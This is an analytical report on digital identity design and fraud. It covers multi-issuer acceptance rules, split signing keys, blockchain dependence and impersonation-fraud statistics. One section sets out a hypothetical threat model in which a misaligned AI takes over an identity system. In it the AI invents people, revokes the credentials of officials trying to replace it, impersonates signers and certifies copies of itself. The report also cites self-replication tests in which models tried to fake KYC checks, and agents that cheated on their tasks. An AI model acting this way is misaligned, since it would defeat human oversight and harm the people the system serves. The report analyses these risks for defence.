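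In his 2023 essay, Buterin replies to people who reject identity systems. He argues that if nobody can tell one person from ten thousand, the wealthy will dominate any open vote or discussion, and people will retreat into closed communities or accept centralised identity after all. This is a prediction, but people who reject identity systems still need to explain what banks should do about deepfaked customers. Diehm and Royer's liability rule is a partial answer, because a bank that has to refund victims has a reason to add its own checks, and it can do this without a national identity layer.

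### Cost and exclusion

Several systems cost more than one because each issuer has to pay for enrolment, security and recovery. Each relying party also has to assess and connect to several issuers. In *SoK*, Ambati, Myers and colleagues (2026) surveyed "self-sovereign" identity, in which people hold and control their own credentials. They found more than 100 registered methods for creating the identifiers these systems use, and credentials from one system often fail to work in another. Users also have to look after their own keys, with no customer-service desk to reset them. Social recovery, in which trusted contacts jointly restore access, requires those contacts to be honest and available.

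Common standards reduce the expense of having several systems. Mark Medum Bundegaard of Partisia, a company that sells identity technology, says in *eIDAS 2.0* (Horton, 2026) that interoperability requires shared cryptographic standards but not a shared database. With shared standards, Elena's Danish bank can check an Italian signature by itself. But companies that adopt the same standard often adopt the same code, which saves money but makes their systems less independent.

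Whether several systems exclude fewer people depends on how relying parties use them. Suppose two issuers each fail to serve 5 per cent of the population, and their failures are unrelated. If a bank accepts either credential, it excludes only the 0.25 per cent of people who have neither. If it demands both, it excludes 9.75 per cent. In practice the failures overlap, because someone without a birth certificate or a fixed address will have trouble with most issuers. The real share excluded would therefore be higher than 0.25 per cent in the first case and lower than 9.75 per cent in the second, but demanding both credentials still cannot exclude fewer people than demanding one of them.

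### Five issuers

Having several issuers can weaken security. If services accept credentials from any of them, an attacker can ignore the well-run issuers and target the weakest. Buterin gives the example that if several companies made Orbs, one dishonest or hacked manufacturer could create an unlimited number of fake identities, however careful the others were. World's developers proposed regular audits of the Orbs to reduce this risk. In case the audits miss a bad Orb, Buterin also wants credentials to be able to prove on demand which manufacturer's Orb produced them, so that services could reject that manufacturer's credentials and keep accepting the rest.

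A simple model shows how much depends on the acceptance rule, which states what evidence a relying party requires. The model assumes that there are five issuers and that an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of compromising each one in a given year, independently of the others. Nobody has measured such a rate, so the comparison matters more than the figures.

If compromising any one of the five issuers lets an attacker impersonate anybody, he fails only when he compromises none of them. The yearly risk is then 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent, nearly five times the 2 per cent risk with a single issuer. If two issuers must agree, the attacker also fails when he compromises exactly one, and the risk falls to 1 − 0.98^5 − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98^4, or 0.38 per cent.

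Now suppose all five use the same supplier's software, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault in it that defeats them all. This common-cause failure raises the total risk to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0038, or about 1.4 per cent.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk that an attacker can impersonate anybody |
|---|---|
| One issuer | 2% |
| Five issuers, any one is enough | 9.6% |
| Five issuers, two must agree | 0.38% |
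| Five issuers, two must agree, 1% risk of a shared fault | 1.4% |
| Five issuers, three must agree, 1% risk of a shared fault | 1.0% |

The acceptance rule and how independent the issuers really are therefore matter more than the number of issuers. With the same five issuers, the risk is 25 times higher under one rule than under the other. If the issuers share a fault, requiring a signature from a third issuer helps little, because the risk stays at or above 1 per cent however many signatures are required.

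The two-issuer rule also limits the damage from a weak issuer. If one of the five has a 10 per cent chance of compromise and there is no shared fault, the risk is 17 per cent when any issuer is enough but only about 1 per cent when two must agree. The model somewhat understates the risk under the two-issuer rule because it treats compromises as independent, whereas an attacker who has broken into one issuer will use what he has learned to try to break into another. But it also overstates the risk by counting any two compromises in the same year, even if the first issuer recovers before the second is compromised.

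Outsiders cannot easily tell whether identity issuers are independent of one another. Five issuers may buy the same face-matching model, run their servers in the same cloud or accept the same forged birth certificate. If all five send a person's recovery codes to the same phone number, whoever controls that number can collect all five credentials. Blockchain Commons' *Reflections on recent conversations about digital identity* raises a similar concern about Google's software for zero-knowledge proofs. The software could be a useful building block for wallets, but only if developers can separate it from the rest of Google's technology. If many national wallets adopted it, up to 27 issuers would share one supplier for that step.

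Relying parties don't all need the same rule for accepting credentials. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which each relying party decides how far to trust each issuer. A forum could then accept any one credential, since a false account does limited harm, while a bank could ask for two before it moved somebody's savings. Some services add up weak signals instead. Human Passport, for example, combines evidence from various online accounts into one score. Such a score is less reliable when the accounts are less independent, so ten accounts that one person opened with the same email address should count for little more than one.

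### Splitting a signing key

An issuer can also apply the two-party rule internally, by dividing its signing key among several institutions. Elena would still enrol once and receive one credential, but no single institution could issue it. World divides iris codes in a similar way.

In the widely used Schnorr signature, the signer computes *s* = *r* + *e*·*k*, modulo a large prime. Here *k* is the private key, *r* is a fresh random number, and anyone can compute *e* from the message and some public values. Suppose a ministry, a court and a data protection authority are institutions 1, 2 and 3. Institution *i* holds *k* + *a*·*i* as its share of the key and *r* + *b*·*i* as its share of the random number, where *a* and *b* are also random. Each institution applies the formula to its own shares and publishes the result *s*ᵢ. The three results lie on a straight line whose value at *i* = 0 is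 the full signature, so any two are enough to find it. With results from the ministry and the court, *s* = 2*s*₁ − *s*₂. The Danish bank receives an ordinary signature and checks it with one public key.

If the institutions generate the signing key *k* jointly, nobody has to assemble it. A thief who steals one share learns nothing about *k*. Practical schemes add steps to stop a dishonest participant from manipulating the random numbers. If each of the three institutions had an independent 2 per cent annual risk of compromise, the chance of two being compromised in the same year would be about 0.12 per cent. Requiring all three to sign would reduce the risk further, but a refusal or outage at any one of them would then stop all new credentials.

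Splitting the key protects against theft, but not against false information. If the court and the data protection authority automatically sign whatever the ministry sends, an intruder in the ministry's matching software can still obtain a valid credential in Elena's name. Each institution has to examine the evidence itself, preferably with different software and staff. Buterin mentions a procedure that also splits the enrolment check among four randomly chosen local people, who must work together in person to register a newcomer. He suggests it as protection against bribery or coercion at enrolment. It would be slow and expensive for a whole country, though perhaps not for the few officials who can change a trusted list.

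### Many issuers on one blockchain

Most self-sovereign identity designs replace a central register with a blockchain. Ambati and colleagues found that the vast majority of the 47 scientific publications they analysed assumed one. They list the resulting dependence on a single, though decentralised, infrastructure among six main obstacles to adoption.

IPTF, a group that works on Ethereum, designed *Resilient Plural Identity* around failures such as the collapse of an issuer or an internet shutdown. It requires that people be able to enrol with a passport, a biometric, an email account or the word of their community, and that no source be compulsory, so that an identity could survive the loss of any one issuer. But in EthSystems' republished version, everyone enrols through a blockchain transaction, so enrolments from all these sources go through the same ledger.

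Unlike a ministry's server, a blockchain keeps copies on thousands of computers, so the record survives the loss of many of them, and outsiders can inspect the entries. The computers do not provide independent checks, however, because they all follow the same rules. If the program that registers identities contains a mistake, every computer will produce the same wrong result. If a key can replace the program, anyone who steals it can change the rules for everyone. High fees or congestion on the network would delay enrolment for every issuer at once. In the five-issuer model, all these faults are part of the 1 per cent that no acceptance rule can remove.

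Designers can reduce this dependence. A bank that keeps its own copy of the issuers' public keys can check their signatures when the blockchain is unavailable, and issuers can also publish revocations in a second place that runs different software. Mayrhofer and colleagues make every centrally coordinated component optional, using such components only to help people find services and to reduce delays. Each person keeps her credentials in a "personal identity agent", a program she can run on a phone, a home server or a cloud service. They built a prototype and formally verified its main security properties, assuming that secure hardware works as specified and that nobody can copy the keys inside it undetected. If many issuers and agents used the same chip, a flaw in it could compromise them all at once.

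## The argument that a misaligned AI could exploit a central identity system

A thief, a dishonest manager or an ordinary bug could corrupt an identity system. The argument about misaligned AI adds a culprit that could act in many places at once, and that might already be running inside the software. It has five premises:

1. *Reliance.* Banks, agencies and employers come to act on one identity system's answers and give up their own checks.
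2. *Automation.* Software makes many of those decisions without a person.
3. *Access.* A misaligned AI could influence that software, because it runs there, writes the code or breaks in.
4. *Persistence.* Its influence could last a long time without anybody noticing.
5. *Power.* The influence would let the AI do things it could not do before.

A search of research preprints found no paper that makes the whole argument, though separate groups of researchers defend parts of it. The conclusion needs all five premises, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each premise were 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, the conclusion would have about a 17 per cent chance. The premises are probably not independent, though, because an agency that replaces its clerks with software automates more decisions and also loses the people who might have noticed a false record.

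### Who holds which premise

The case for reliance comes mostly from work on privacy. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) examines identifiers that people keep for life and use everywhere. Their designers assumed that each would stay within a limited domain, that mainly trusted institutions would hold it, and that linking records across domains would need consent or a court's permission. The paper argues that these assumptions no longer hold, because so many organisations now ask for the same identifier and AI can connect the records. It deals with exposure of data rather than control of decisions, but it describes how one identifier spreads.

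*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest case for expecting states to automate administration. States compete with one another, software is faster and eventually cheaper than officials, and AI systems that stay under control do not take bribes or build their own power bases. But the paper argues that automation would also remove officials' judgement in applying rules and the ability of police and soldiers to refuse orders, which have kept even harsh governments partly dependent on the people they rule. A clerk who knows a pensioner can pay her after a failed identity scan, but only if the clerk still has the authority to do so.

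However, Kulveit and colleagues think the danger can arise without a power grab by AI. They argue that people lose influence because every institution has its own good reasons to automate, even if each AI system does what its operators asked. An audit that found no hostile AI in an identity system would address the premise about access but not their concern.

Support for the access premise is more speculative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and printed some of their anonymous comments, which are individual opinions and not findings of the panel. One expert expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would allow misaligned agents to mount sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The comments also include the view that methods for detecting scheming AI could reduce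 the danger in time. Another participant expected many narrow agents, each pursuing a specific goal, instead of a single superintelligence. This scenario fits identity systems rather well, since an AI that an agency rewarded for reducing reported fraud might learn to refuse everyone who is hard to verify, without any larger plan.

Davidson and colleagues (2025) study AI-enabled coups, in which human leaders use AI to seize power. They treat secret loyalties, in which an AI system covertly serves one person or group, as a key risk factor. An AI that secretly obeyed a minister would not be misaligned from the minister's point of view, but it would still need access to the identity system and would still have to avoid notice. Most of the argument about a misaligned AI therefore applies to this scenario too, with a human conspirator in the AI's place. This scenario may also be more plausible,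 since a minister can order the software's installation.

*SoulAuth* (2026), a design for an identity system for both people and long-lived AI agents, points out that such a system can keep running after a serious failure. Once the software has trusted the wrong party, it may open a session for that party, write the wrong name into the audit log and pass the false identity to other systems. A misaligned AI could therefore continue to exert influence through the system's normal operation. How often people would notice this and how much access AI systems actually have are separate, empirical questions.

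### What control of identity would give

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot open a bank account, own a company or sign a lease in its own name. Control over identity decisions would let it bypass this restriction.

The AI would gain most from inventing people. If it could make an issuer certify a person who does not exist, it could use that identity to open an account, register a company, rent servers and hire real employees who never meet their employer. A few dozen invented people could sit on each other's boards and vouch for each other's invoices. Adler and colleagues mention a slower, admittedly speculative scheme in which AI agents create personas that join the volunteer communities maintaining vital open-source software. Asking newcomers for proof of identity would protect these communities well, unless the proof came from a corrupted issuer.

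The AI could also use the system to block real people. Mayrhofer and colleagues list this kind of tampering among the threats to identity systems: an attacker may alter a person's attributes to reduce or expand what she can do. Removing a doctor's licence from her credential would stop her prescribing, and cancelling an investigator's credential would lock him out of the records he is investigating. Even a temporary block could make someone miss a vote or a court deadline if it came at the right moment.

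A misaligned AI that could issue credentials could also gain access to other systems by impersonating officials. If a treasury releases payments when two named officials sign, anyone who can issue credentials in their names can release payments. The AI could likewise impersonate the people who approve software updates at a power company or additions to the European trusted lists. Identity systems are unusual in this respect because other systems use them to check who is authorized to give instructions.

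AI agents that carry a human's authority are a newer target. A shop that deals with an agent needs to know who the customer is, whether she authorised this agent and for what. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organisations admit only registered agents. Each agent's credential would be traceable to a legally responsible person and encode what that person allowed, and the shop's software would check it without contacting anyone. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls a similar set of controls "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" rule. Under these controls, a firm would also record the agent's software version, its spending limits and how to revoke its authority, and keep monitoring it because agents change.

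A misaligned AI that controlled the registrar could certify a thousand copies of itself as assistants to a thousand real people, and shops would accept them without asking those people. The spending limits would restrain the copies only if someone other than the registrar set them. False certificates would also earn more trust as the scheme succeeded. Adler and colleagues argue that once owners of trustworthy agents have an incentive to verify them, unverified agents look suspicious.

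### Capture and quiet manipulation

Capture means gaining lasting control over which identities the system issues, accepts or refuses. Quiet manipulation means changing selected decisions of this kind while the system appears to work normally. Two invented cases show how the two would unfold differently.

In a hypothetical case of capture, a small state hires an AI system to run its wallet service. At first, officials approve every change. After three years without a serious error, the ministry lets the AI install updates, revoke credentials and answer appeals by itself. Officials log in to the control panel with credentials from the same wallet. When the ministry decides to switch suppliers, the AI revokes the credentials of the nine people who could remove it and rejects their appeals. The wallet still works for everyone else. The ministry can still unplug the servers, but that would stop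 salaries, prescriptions and pensions across the country, so it begins to look for a compromise.

An AI that maintains the face-matching software for a large country's national register could quietly manipulate it by adding an exception that affects only ten of the register's 100 million daily checks. Over a year, the exception could let 40 invented people enrol and make one auditor's selfie fail whenever she tried to open certain procurement files. She might assume the light was bad and try again the next day. Her experience would not seem strange in Rajasthan, where 31 per cent of face requests failed in early 2025.

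| | Capture | Quiet manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Access the AI needs | Keys, updates, revocation and the administrators' own accounts | Influence over a few decisions, perhaps through one component |
| What people see | Administrators locked out, and a public dispute | Ordinary errors |
| What the AI gains | Protection from removal, and a threat to hold over the state | Money, helpers and entry to other systems |
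| What would end it | A rebuilt system, at the price of an outage | Somebody who compares the records with outside evidence |

Capture is more dramatic than quiet manipulation but less plausible, because it requires a state to give up all its other means of control. The ministry in the example could have prevented capture by keeping a few paper-based or hardware logins outside the wallet. Quiet manipulation requires much less access and could lead to capture, for instance if one of the 40 invented people got a job as an administrator.

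An identity system that protects against impersonation isn't necessarily protected against takeover. *SoulAuth* is meant to prevent a system from attributing actions to the wrong party, but it treats the complete compromise of the signing keys, stored records and core software as a failure of the foundations, outside its ordinary threat model. That is reasonable for a software design, but it means someone else has to plan for a takeover.

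### Easier routes, force and the courts

A capable AI might have no reason to attack an identity system. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode on whether AI models could run unauthorised copies of themselves inside AI companies, focuses on computing power as the target. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. The podcast traces the motive to training that rewards models for appearing to solve a problem by any available means, and more computing power helps with almost any problem. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise singled out AI infrastructure suppliers as extremely vulnerable, because controlling their computers would help an AI increase its own capabilities.

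This objection is persuasive for an AI still inside a laboratory, where stealing computing time takes fewer steps than corrupting a national register and doesn't require any invented people. It is less persuasive for an AI that has left the laboratory and has to pay for servers, hire people and avoid shutdown for years. It doesn't apply to a narrow system that an agency has already installed to decide identity cases, since that system would not have chosen the register as a target.

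Another objection is that an identity system has no police, weapons or money, and the bodies that have them can ignore it. A colonel who receives a strange order with a valid signature can telephone the general, whose voice and habits he knows. But this protection depends on people in the chain of command. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate parts of their security forces too, and an autonomous unit that checks only the signature would accept the order. Until that happens, false credentials are more dangerous in banking and administration, where software already acts on a valid login without a person confirming it.

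Courts and offices can also overrule an identity system or limit its use. In 2018, as Adler and colleagues note, India's Supreme Court ruled that banks may not require Aadhaar details to open an account. A court can order a ministry to restore a record, and a bank can give a known customer access without using the identity system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports this objection more generally. It accepts that stopping one AI instance may not stop a process that runs across many machines and organisations, but argues that isolation between parts, shared authorisation and tested shutdown procedures can keep such a network under control.

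Overruling would work well against capture, because the dispute would be public and a whole government would be on one side of it. It would work badly against quiet manipulation, because the auditor in the example would have to suspect that somebody had singled her out and then persuade a judge to doubt a system that works for everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues add that officials may need other AI systems to review decisions too complex for people to follow. If the reviewing model came from the same supplier as the face-matching software, it might have the same fault. Courts are therefore a good reason to doubt that a takeover would last, but someone targeted by quiet manipulation might not bring a case.

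### Identity checks as an obstacle to a rogue AI

A central identity system could instead hinder a misaligned AI, because an AI operating without human permission needs accounts, money and accomplices, and strong identity checks make all three harder to get. Some experimental evidence supports this objection. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures whether AI models could copy themselves across the internet. It divides the task into four capabilities: obtaining the model's own files, installing them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and staying out of human control afterwards.

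One test imitated a bank's "know your customer" check. The model had to fool a simple verification system by producing an identity card for an invented person and a matching selfie. Every model failed. Some drew the card from basic shapes with a graphics program, and the results looked nothing like a real document. The same models could navigate cloud providers' websites and send cryptocurrency, and they had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. Identity checks were therefore among the few remaining obstacles. AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers to ordinary banking without human helpers, and *RepliBench* warned that such help might be enough to make self-replication possible.

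That barrier has probably weakened a great deal. AISI expected later models to do much better because image generators improved soon after the tests. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, success on simplified replication tasks, which included passing identity checks, rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to more than 60 per cent by mid-2025. AISI cautions that it saw these gains only in controlled, simplified environments. Even so, the men in Ahmedabad allegedly used consumer software to make a video that passed a real face check, and a late-2026 model could use the same tools.

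Strong identity systems do not rely on the picture alone, and better image generation does not help an AI pass their other checks. If a bank looks up the card's number in an official register, it will reject even a perfect image of an invented person's card, because that person is not in the register. An AI that has only an image of Ruth's face cannot log in if the login requires a key stored in her phone. If enrolment includes the in-person evidence that Adler and colleagues recommend, nobody can send an AI to collect credentials.

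The AI would then need a real person's identity, which it could steal, rent or obtain by recruiting someone. Each method carries risks that forging pictures doesn't. A recruited helper can talk to the police, a theft victim can cancel her credential, and a bank that closes one account can also refuse the next one under the same name. Getting identities would still be possible, and at the $40 mentioned for a World ID, an AI that can earn cryptocurrency might afford a hundred credentials. Strong identity checks would limit how many accounts the AI had and how long it kept them, which matters a lot if its plan depends on having many accounts.

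Cryptocurrency also offers a way around the banks. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) observes that rules against money laundering assume a human account holder. When an AI agent controls a wallet and trades by itself, it is unclear whether the customer is the person who deployed it or the company that made the model. Criminals could also pass money through a chain of agents to hide who owns the money. The registration scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* would help here. The paper compares an unregistered agent to an unidentified worker, whom no sensible firm would employ. An escaped AI with no legal owner could not register honestly, and fewer businesses would deal with it as more of them required registration.

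All these benefits concern an AI outside the identity system that has to get past it. An AI that already runs the matching software or handles appeals decides who passes, so it doesn't need to pass a check itself. The more thoroughly a country blocks other ways of getting accounts and money, the more an AI gains by corrupting the checks.

A simple model shows when the obstacle outweighs the new target. Let *a* be the chance that a rogue AI gains a lasting foothold in a country with weak identity checks, and *b* the smaller chance in a country with strong ones that remain intact. Let *c* be the chance that the AI corrupts the strong system. Assume that it then certainly gains a foothold and does *m* times as much harm as it otherwise would. Strong identity reduces the expected harm if

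*a* > (1 − *c*)*b* + *cm*, which is the same as *c* < (*a* − *b*)/(*m* − *b*).

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the values below are only illustrations.

| Foothold with weak checks (*a*) | Foothold with strong, intact checks (*b*) | Harm if the AI corrupts the system (*m*) | Strong identity helps if the chance of corruption (*c*) is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5 times | 6.3% |
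| 50% | 20% | 20 times | 1.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 5 times | 1.1% |

In the last row, the checks hardly slow the AI down, so even a small chance of corruption cancels their benefit. A selfie check that an ordinary image generator can beat belongs in that row, while a register lookup combined with a key may belong in the first. The model leaves out human fraud, and preventing that fraud is a reason for strong identity checks whatever one believes about misaligned AI.

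An identity system can also become a stronger obstacle to a misaligned AI without becoming a more attractive target. An AI outside the system is hindered by the need for a real person, a physical document and a key that somebody physically holds, and several issuers can each require those. An AI would want to corrupt the system because one issuer's answer settles every identity check. A bank that asks for credentials from two independent issuers before it opens a business account keeps *b* low and also lowers *c*, though it will turn away honest customers who have only one.

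## How much impersonation fraud strong identity checks prevent

Governments justify strong digital identity mainly by the fraud it should stop. How much it stops depends first on whether the impostor has to pass an identity check. He has to pass one to open a bank account in a woman's name. But if he phones her mother in a clone of her voice and begs for money, the check doesn't stop him, because the mother logs in as herself and sends it.

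### Bank accounts and job applications

A signed credential like Elena's helps most against accounts opened under a false identity, because a deepfake is useless there unless it has already fooled the issuer into granting a credential. Banks record small losses from false applications, but these figures understate the problem because criminals also need accounts in other people's names to receive money they steal elsewhere.

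Some fraudsters get accounts from willing holders. Nearly all adults in Singapore have Singpass, a national digital identity for logging in to public services and banks. The Singapore Police Force's *15 Persons Investigated for Their Suspected Involvement* (2025) reports that some suspects allegedly sold their Singpass credentials, which other people then used to open bank accounts and register phone lines. Others had given theirs up after receiving false job offers.

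A key also protects an existing account better than a password or a texted code, because a victim can't read it out over the phone. Taylor, in *Ten Axioms for Digital Identity Design*, argues that passkeys stop people from surrendering a credential but not from using it under coercion. Deception can have the same effect. The Singapore Police Force's *Five Persons Arrested For Fraudulently Obtaining Singpass Accounts* (2026) describes 26 reports from people who answered job advertisements on Carousell, an online marketplace. Scammers persuaded them to send copies of their identity cards and to change the phone numbers and email addresses on their own Singpass accounts, so the scammers didn't need an update kit like the one the men in Ahmedabad used to change a phone number.

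Fraud by fake job applicants is harder to assess. In CyberScoop's *Everyone's building AI agents*, Devin Lynch, a former American cybersecurity official, lists hiring as one way AI impersonators can get into an organization. He claims that one operator could run a hundred synthetic employees for the cost of one salary, but gives no data. An employer who asked for a signed credential would keep out invented applicants and people using stolen names, but not a real person who passes the interview and lets somebody else do the work. The $362.9 million in employment fraud that the FBI reported for 2025 doesn't measure this problem, because that category covers jobseekers cheated by fake employers.

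### Arup and the Singapore chief executive

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction and suspected fraud. The employee was reassured after joining a video conference with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

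The employee was authorised to make payments, so a stronger login would not have blocked them. A signed credential would have helped only if Arup had required the finance chief to approve large transfers with his own key, because the meeting, however convincing, could not have supplied that approval.

The same rule can fail if the person deceived is the one who signs. Eftsure, which sells protection against payment fraud, reports in its *Payment Fraud Index* (2026) that a chief executive in Singapore sent US$36.3 million over four days in April 2026 after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as his chairman. Police recovered US$9.7 million. The chief executive's own signature would have been genuine, so the firm would have needed to require the chairman's as well to stop the transfers.

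When a scammer clones a relative's voice, no employer can impose such a rule. Ruth's mother could hang up and call Ruth's usual number, which requires no digital identity, but a caller who sounds injured or frightened is trying to stop her from thinking of it.

### What the official figures count

The FBI's complaint centre counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts the losses from these 22,364 complaints at $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion Americans reported losing in total. Cloned-voice calls from supposed relatives in distress accounted for just over $5 million. Most of the losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

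The FBI recorded $3 billion of losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers. At most $261 million of that came from complaints that mentioned AI, because investment scams made up the rest of the losses in those complaints.

But victims often don't know whether a voice or picture was synthetic, so SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor. That is probably right, although complaints that mention AI may also include schemes that used no deepfake and only promised AI-run trading. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) tries to correct for unreported fraud and estimates total losses at about seven times the FBI's figure. Its AI figure, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to be the same count scaled up and adds little evidence about AI's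 share.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, distinguishes unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, from authorised fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into making it. It doesn't report AI-enabled fraud separately. British fraud losses came to £1.28 billion in 2025. Unauthorised losses fell by 5 per cent and authorised losses rose by 19 per cent.

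| Fraud in Britain, 2025 | Losses | Share of total | Could a stronger check on the customer help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card accounts opened in someone else's name | £16.1m | 1% | Yes, at opening |
| Takeover of card accounts | £37.8m | 3% | Yes, at login and recovery |
| Unauthorised transfers by internet, telephone or mobile banking | £104.4m | 8% | Yes, at login and when approving a transfer |
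| Remote purchases with stolen card details | £423.5m | 33% | Yes, if the seller asks for it |
| Authorised payments meant for somebody else, such as a real supplier, boss or bank | £139.3m | 11% | Only if the caller or payee must also prove who they are |
| Authorised payments to dishonest sellers, investment schemes, false lovers and the like | £437.2m | 34% | Hardly |
| Lost, stolen and counterfeit cards, and cheques | £121.4m | 9% | Hardly |

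The first three rows add up to £158 million, which is 12 per cent of British losses. Signing keys could have prevented at most that share, or 45 per cent if every seller in the world also required a signature for every remote purchase. Both figures assume that no criminal would have switched to another method. Most of these frauds needed no AI.

Annual totals are a poor guide to rare, very large frauds. British banks recorded only £5.6 million of losses from impersonated chief executives, the lowest since 2021, and one loss the size of Arup's would have more than quadrupled that figure. In Singapore, losses from business email compromise rose from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million a year later. If police counted the US$36.3 million case (about S$46 million) as business email compromise, it explains more than the whole rise, though the number of cases also rose by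 68 per cent.

Companies that sell verification report much faster growth. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a projection by one of them, Shufti, that deepfake identity fraud would rise by 495 per cent in a year. Forged documents account for more than nine-tenths of that rise. They made up only 12 per cent of the deepfakes Shufti recorded in 2025, but it expects them to multiply by 40. Its figures imply that live video deepfakes and face swaps together would hardly grow. The figures also include attempts, many of which fail. In Britain, the fraud-detection company BioCatch counted 62 per cent more scam attempts in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK social engineering scams jump 62% as fraud tactics shift*, while confirmed cases of authorised fraud rose by 7 per cent. Better blocking by banks could explain part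 of the gap, but losses are still a safer measure of harm than attempts.

### Fraud in countries where almost everyone has a digital identity

Strong identity has not been enough to end impersonation fraud in Sweden or Singapore. Nearly every Swedish adult has BankID, a bank-issued digital identity that people also use to approve payments. Yet the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) describes payments in Sweden as generally safe but fraud as a major problem. Singapore lost S$913 million to scams and cybercrime in 2025, according to Eftsure. That is more than four times as much per resident as British banks recorded, although the comparison is loose because Singapore's figure comes from police reports and includes losses outside the banks.

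Much of this money leaves through payments that the victims make themselves.

| Country | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, first half of 2026 | Reported scams in which the victim made the transfer | 80.8% of cases |
| Latvia, 2025 | Fraudulent electronic payments that passed secure authentication | 89% of payments |
| Sweden | Proceeds of fraud by social manipulation | About half of all fraud proceeds |
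| Britain, 2025 | Payments that the victim authorised | 45% of losses, 6% of cases |

The Singaporean figure is from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), the Latvian figure is from an article by Latvia's central bank that RegAlert (2026) reproduces, and the Swedish estimate is from Brå, the national crime prevention council. The measures differ in important ways. In Latvia, a payment can pass authentication because a thief used a code the victim gave him, and Brå also counts victims who hand over information instead of paying. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor* (2026) adds that newer scams blur the line between authorised and unauthorised fraud.

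A high share of authorised fraud, in which victims authorise the payment themselves, doesn't show that the identity checks failed. If a check stopped all other fraud, that share would be 100 per cent. The figures do show that making Singpass or BankID harder to forge would leave most of Singapore's scams and a large part of Sweden's losses unaffected.

In the usual Singaporean scam by false officials, a caller who claims to work for a bank or telephone company asks the victim about a suspicious transaction. When she denies making it, he transfers her to a "government officer", who accuses her of money laundering and tells her to move her savings to a "safety account". Some victims hand over cash, gold or luxury watches in person, which no digital identity system can detect. A few still believe the caller even after the police have spoken to them. By the end of June 2026, police had used a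 new law 18 times to order banks to restrict the accounts of such victims.

### Before and after a stronger check

Controlled studies are hard to find because banks and states usually introduce a new check for everybody at once. Most of the available evidence compares one year with another, and other things changed between those years too.

The largest-scale experience with strong identity checks comes from strong customer authentication, an EU requirement that people confirm many electronic payments with a second kind of evidence, such as a code or BankID in addition to a card. According to NoCash's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority found that it still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, especially with cards, but that criminals increasingly manipulate the payer. The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags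 stable fraud rates but rising losses* gives total losses of €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024. Fraud stayed at about 0.002 per cent of the value of payments, so the rise in losses partly reflects more payments. The totals are also uncertain, since the new report puts 2022 losses at €3.4 billion, while the two authorities' earlier report put them at €4.3 billion, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025).

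British fraud losses from remote card purchases hardly changed between 2016 and 2025, from £432 million to £424 million, but the number of cases more than doubled and the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits one-time codes and similar checks with lowering the average. Criminals now trick victims into revealing a code and use it to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. Even so, total card fraud fell by about a third relative to spending, from 0.084 to 0.057 on UK Finance's ratio. The checks and the banks' detection software probably both contributed to this fall.

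A signature tied to one website, like Ruth's passkey, would prevent fraud that relies on stolen codes. Singpass introduced passkeys on 1 July 2026, at first in a trial version for iPhones. Phishing losses in Singapore had already fallen from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026, so passkeys can't explain that drop. Their later effect will also be hard to measure, because users can still log in with texted codes or a face check, and a scammer can steer them to whichever method suits him.

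The proceeds of telephone fraud in Sweden fell by 40 per cent in 2024, according to the police report *NBC nationell lägesbild December 2024* (Polismyndigheten, 2025), although the country had no new identity system. The police thought the likely cause was action by the banks, such as limits on transfers through the payment app Swish and closer monitoring of transactions. In Norway, telephone companies began to block fraudulent calls jointly in November 2024. Finans Norge's *Norske bankers bekjempelse av svindel* (2026) says that Norway's BankID app may also have helped, because it tells customers more clearly what they are about to approve. Neither country's figures separate the effects of these measures. But limits, monitoring and clearer messages can all help when a fraudster deceives the genuine customer, whereas stronger proof of identity can't.

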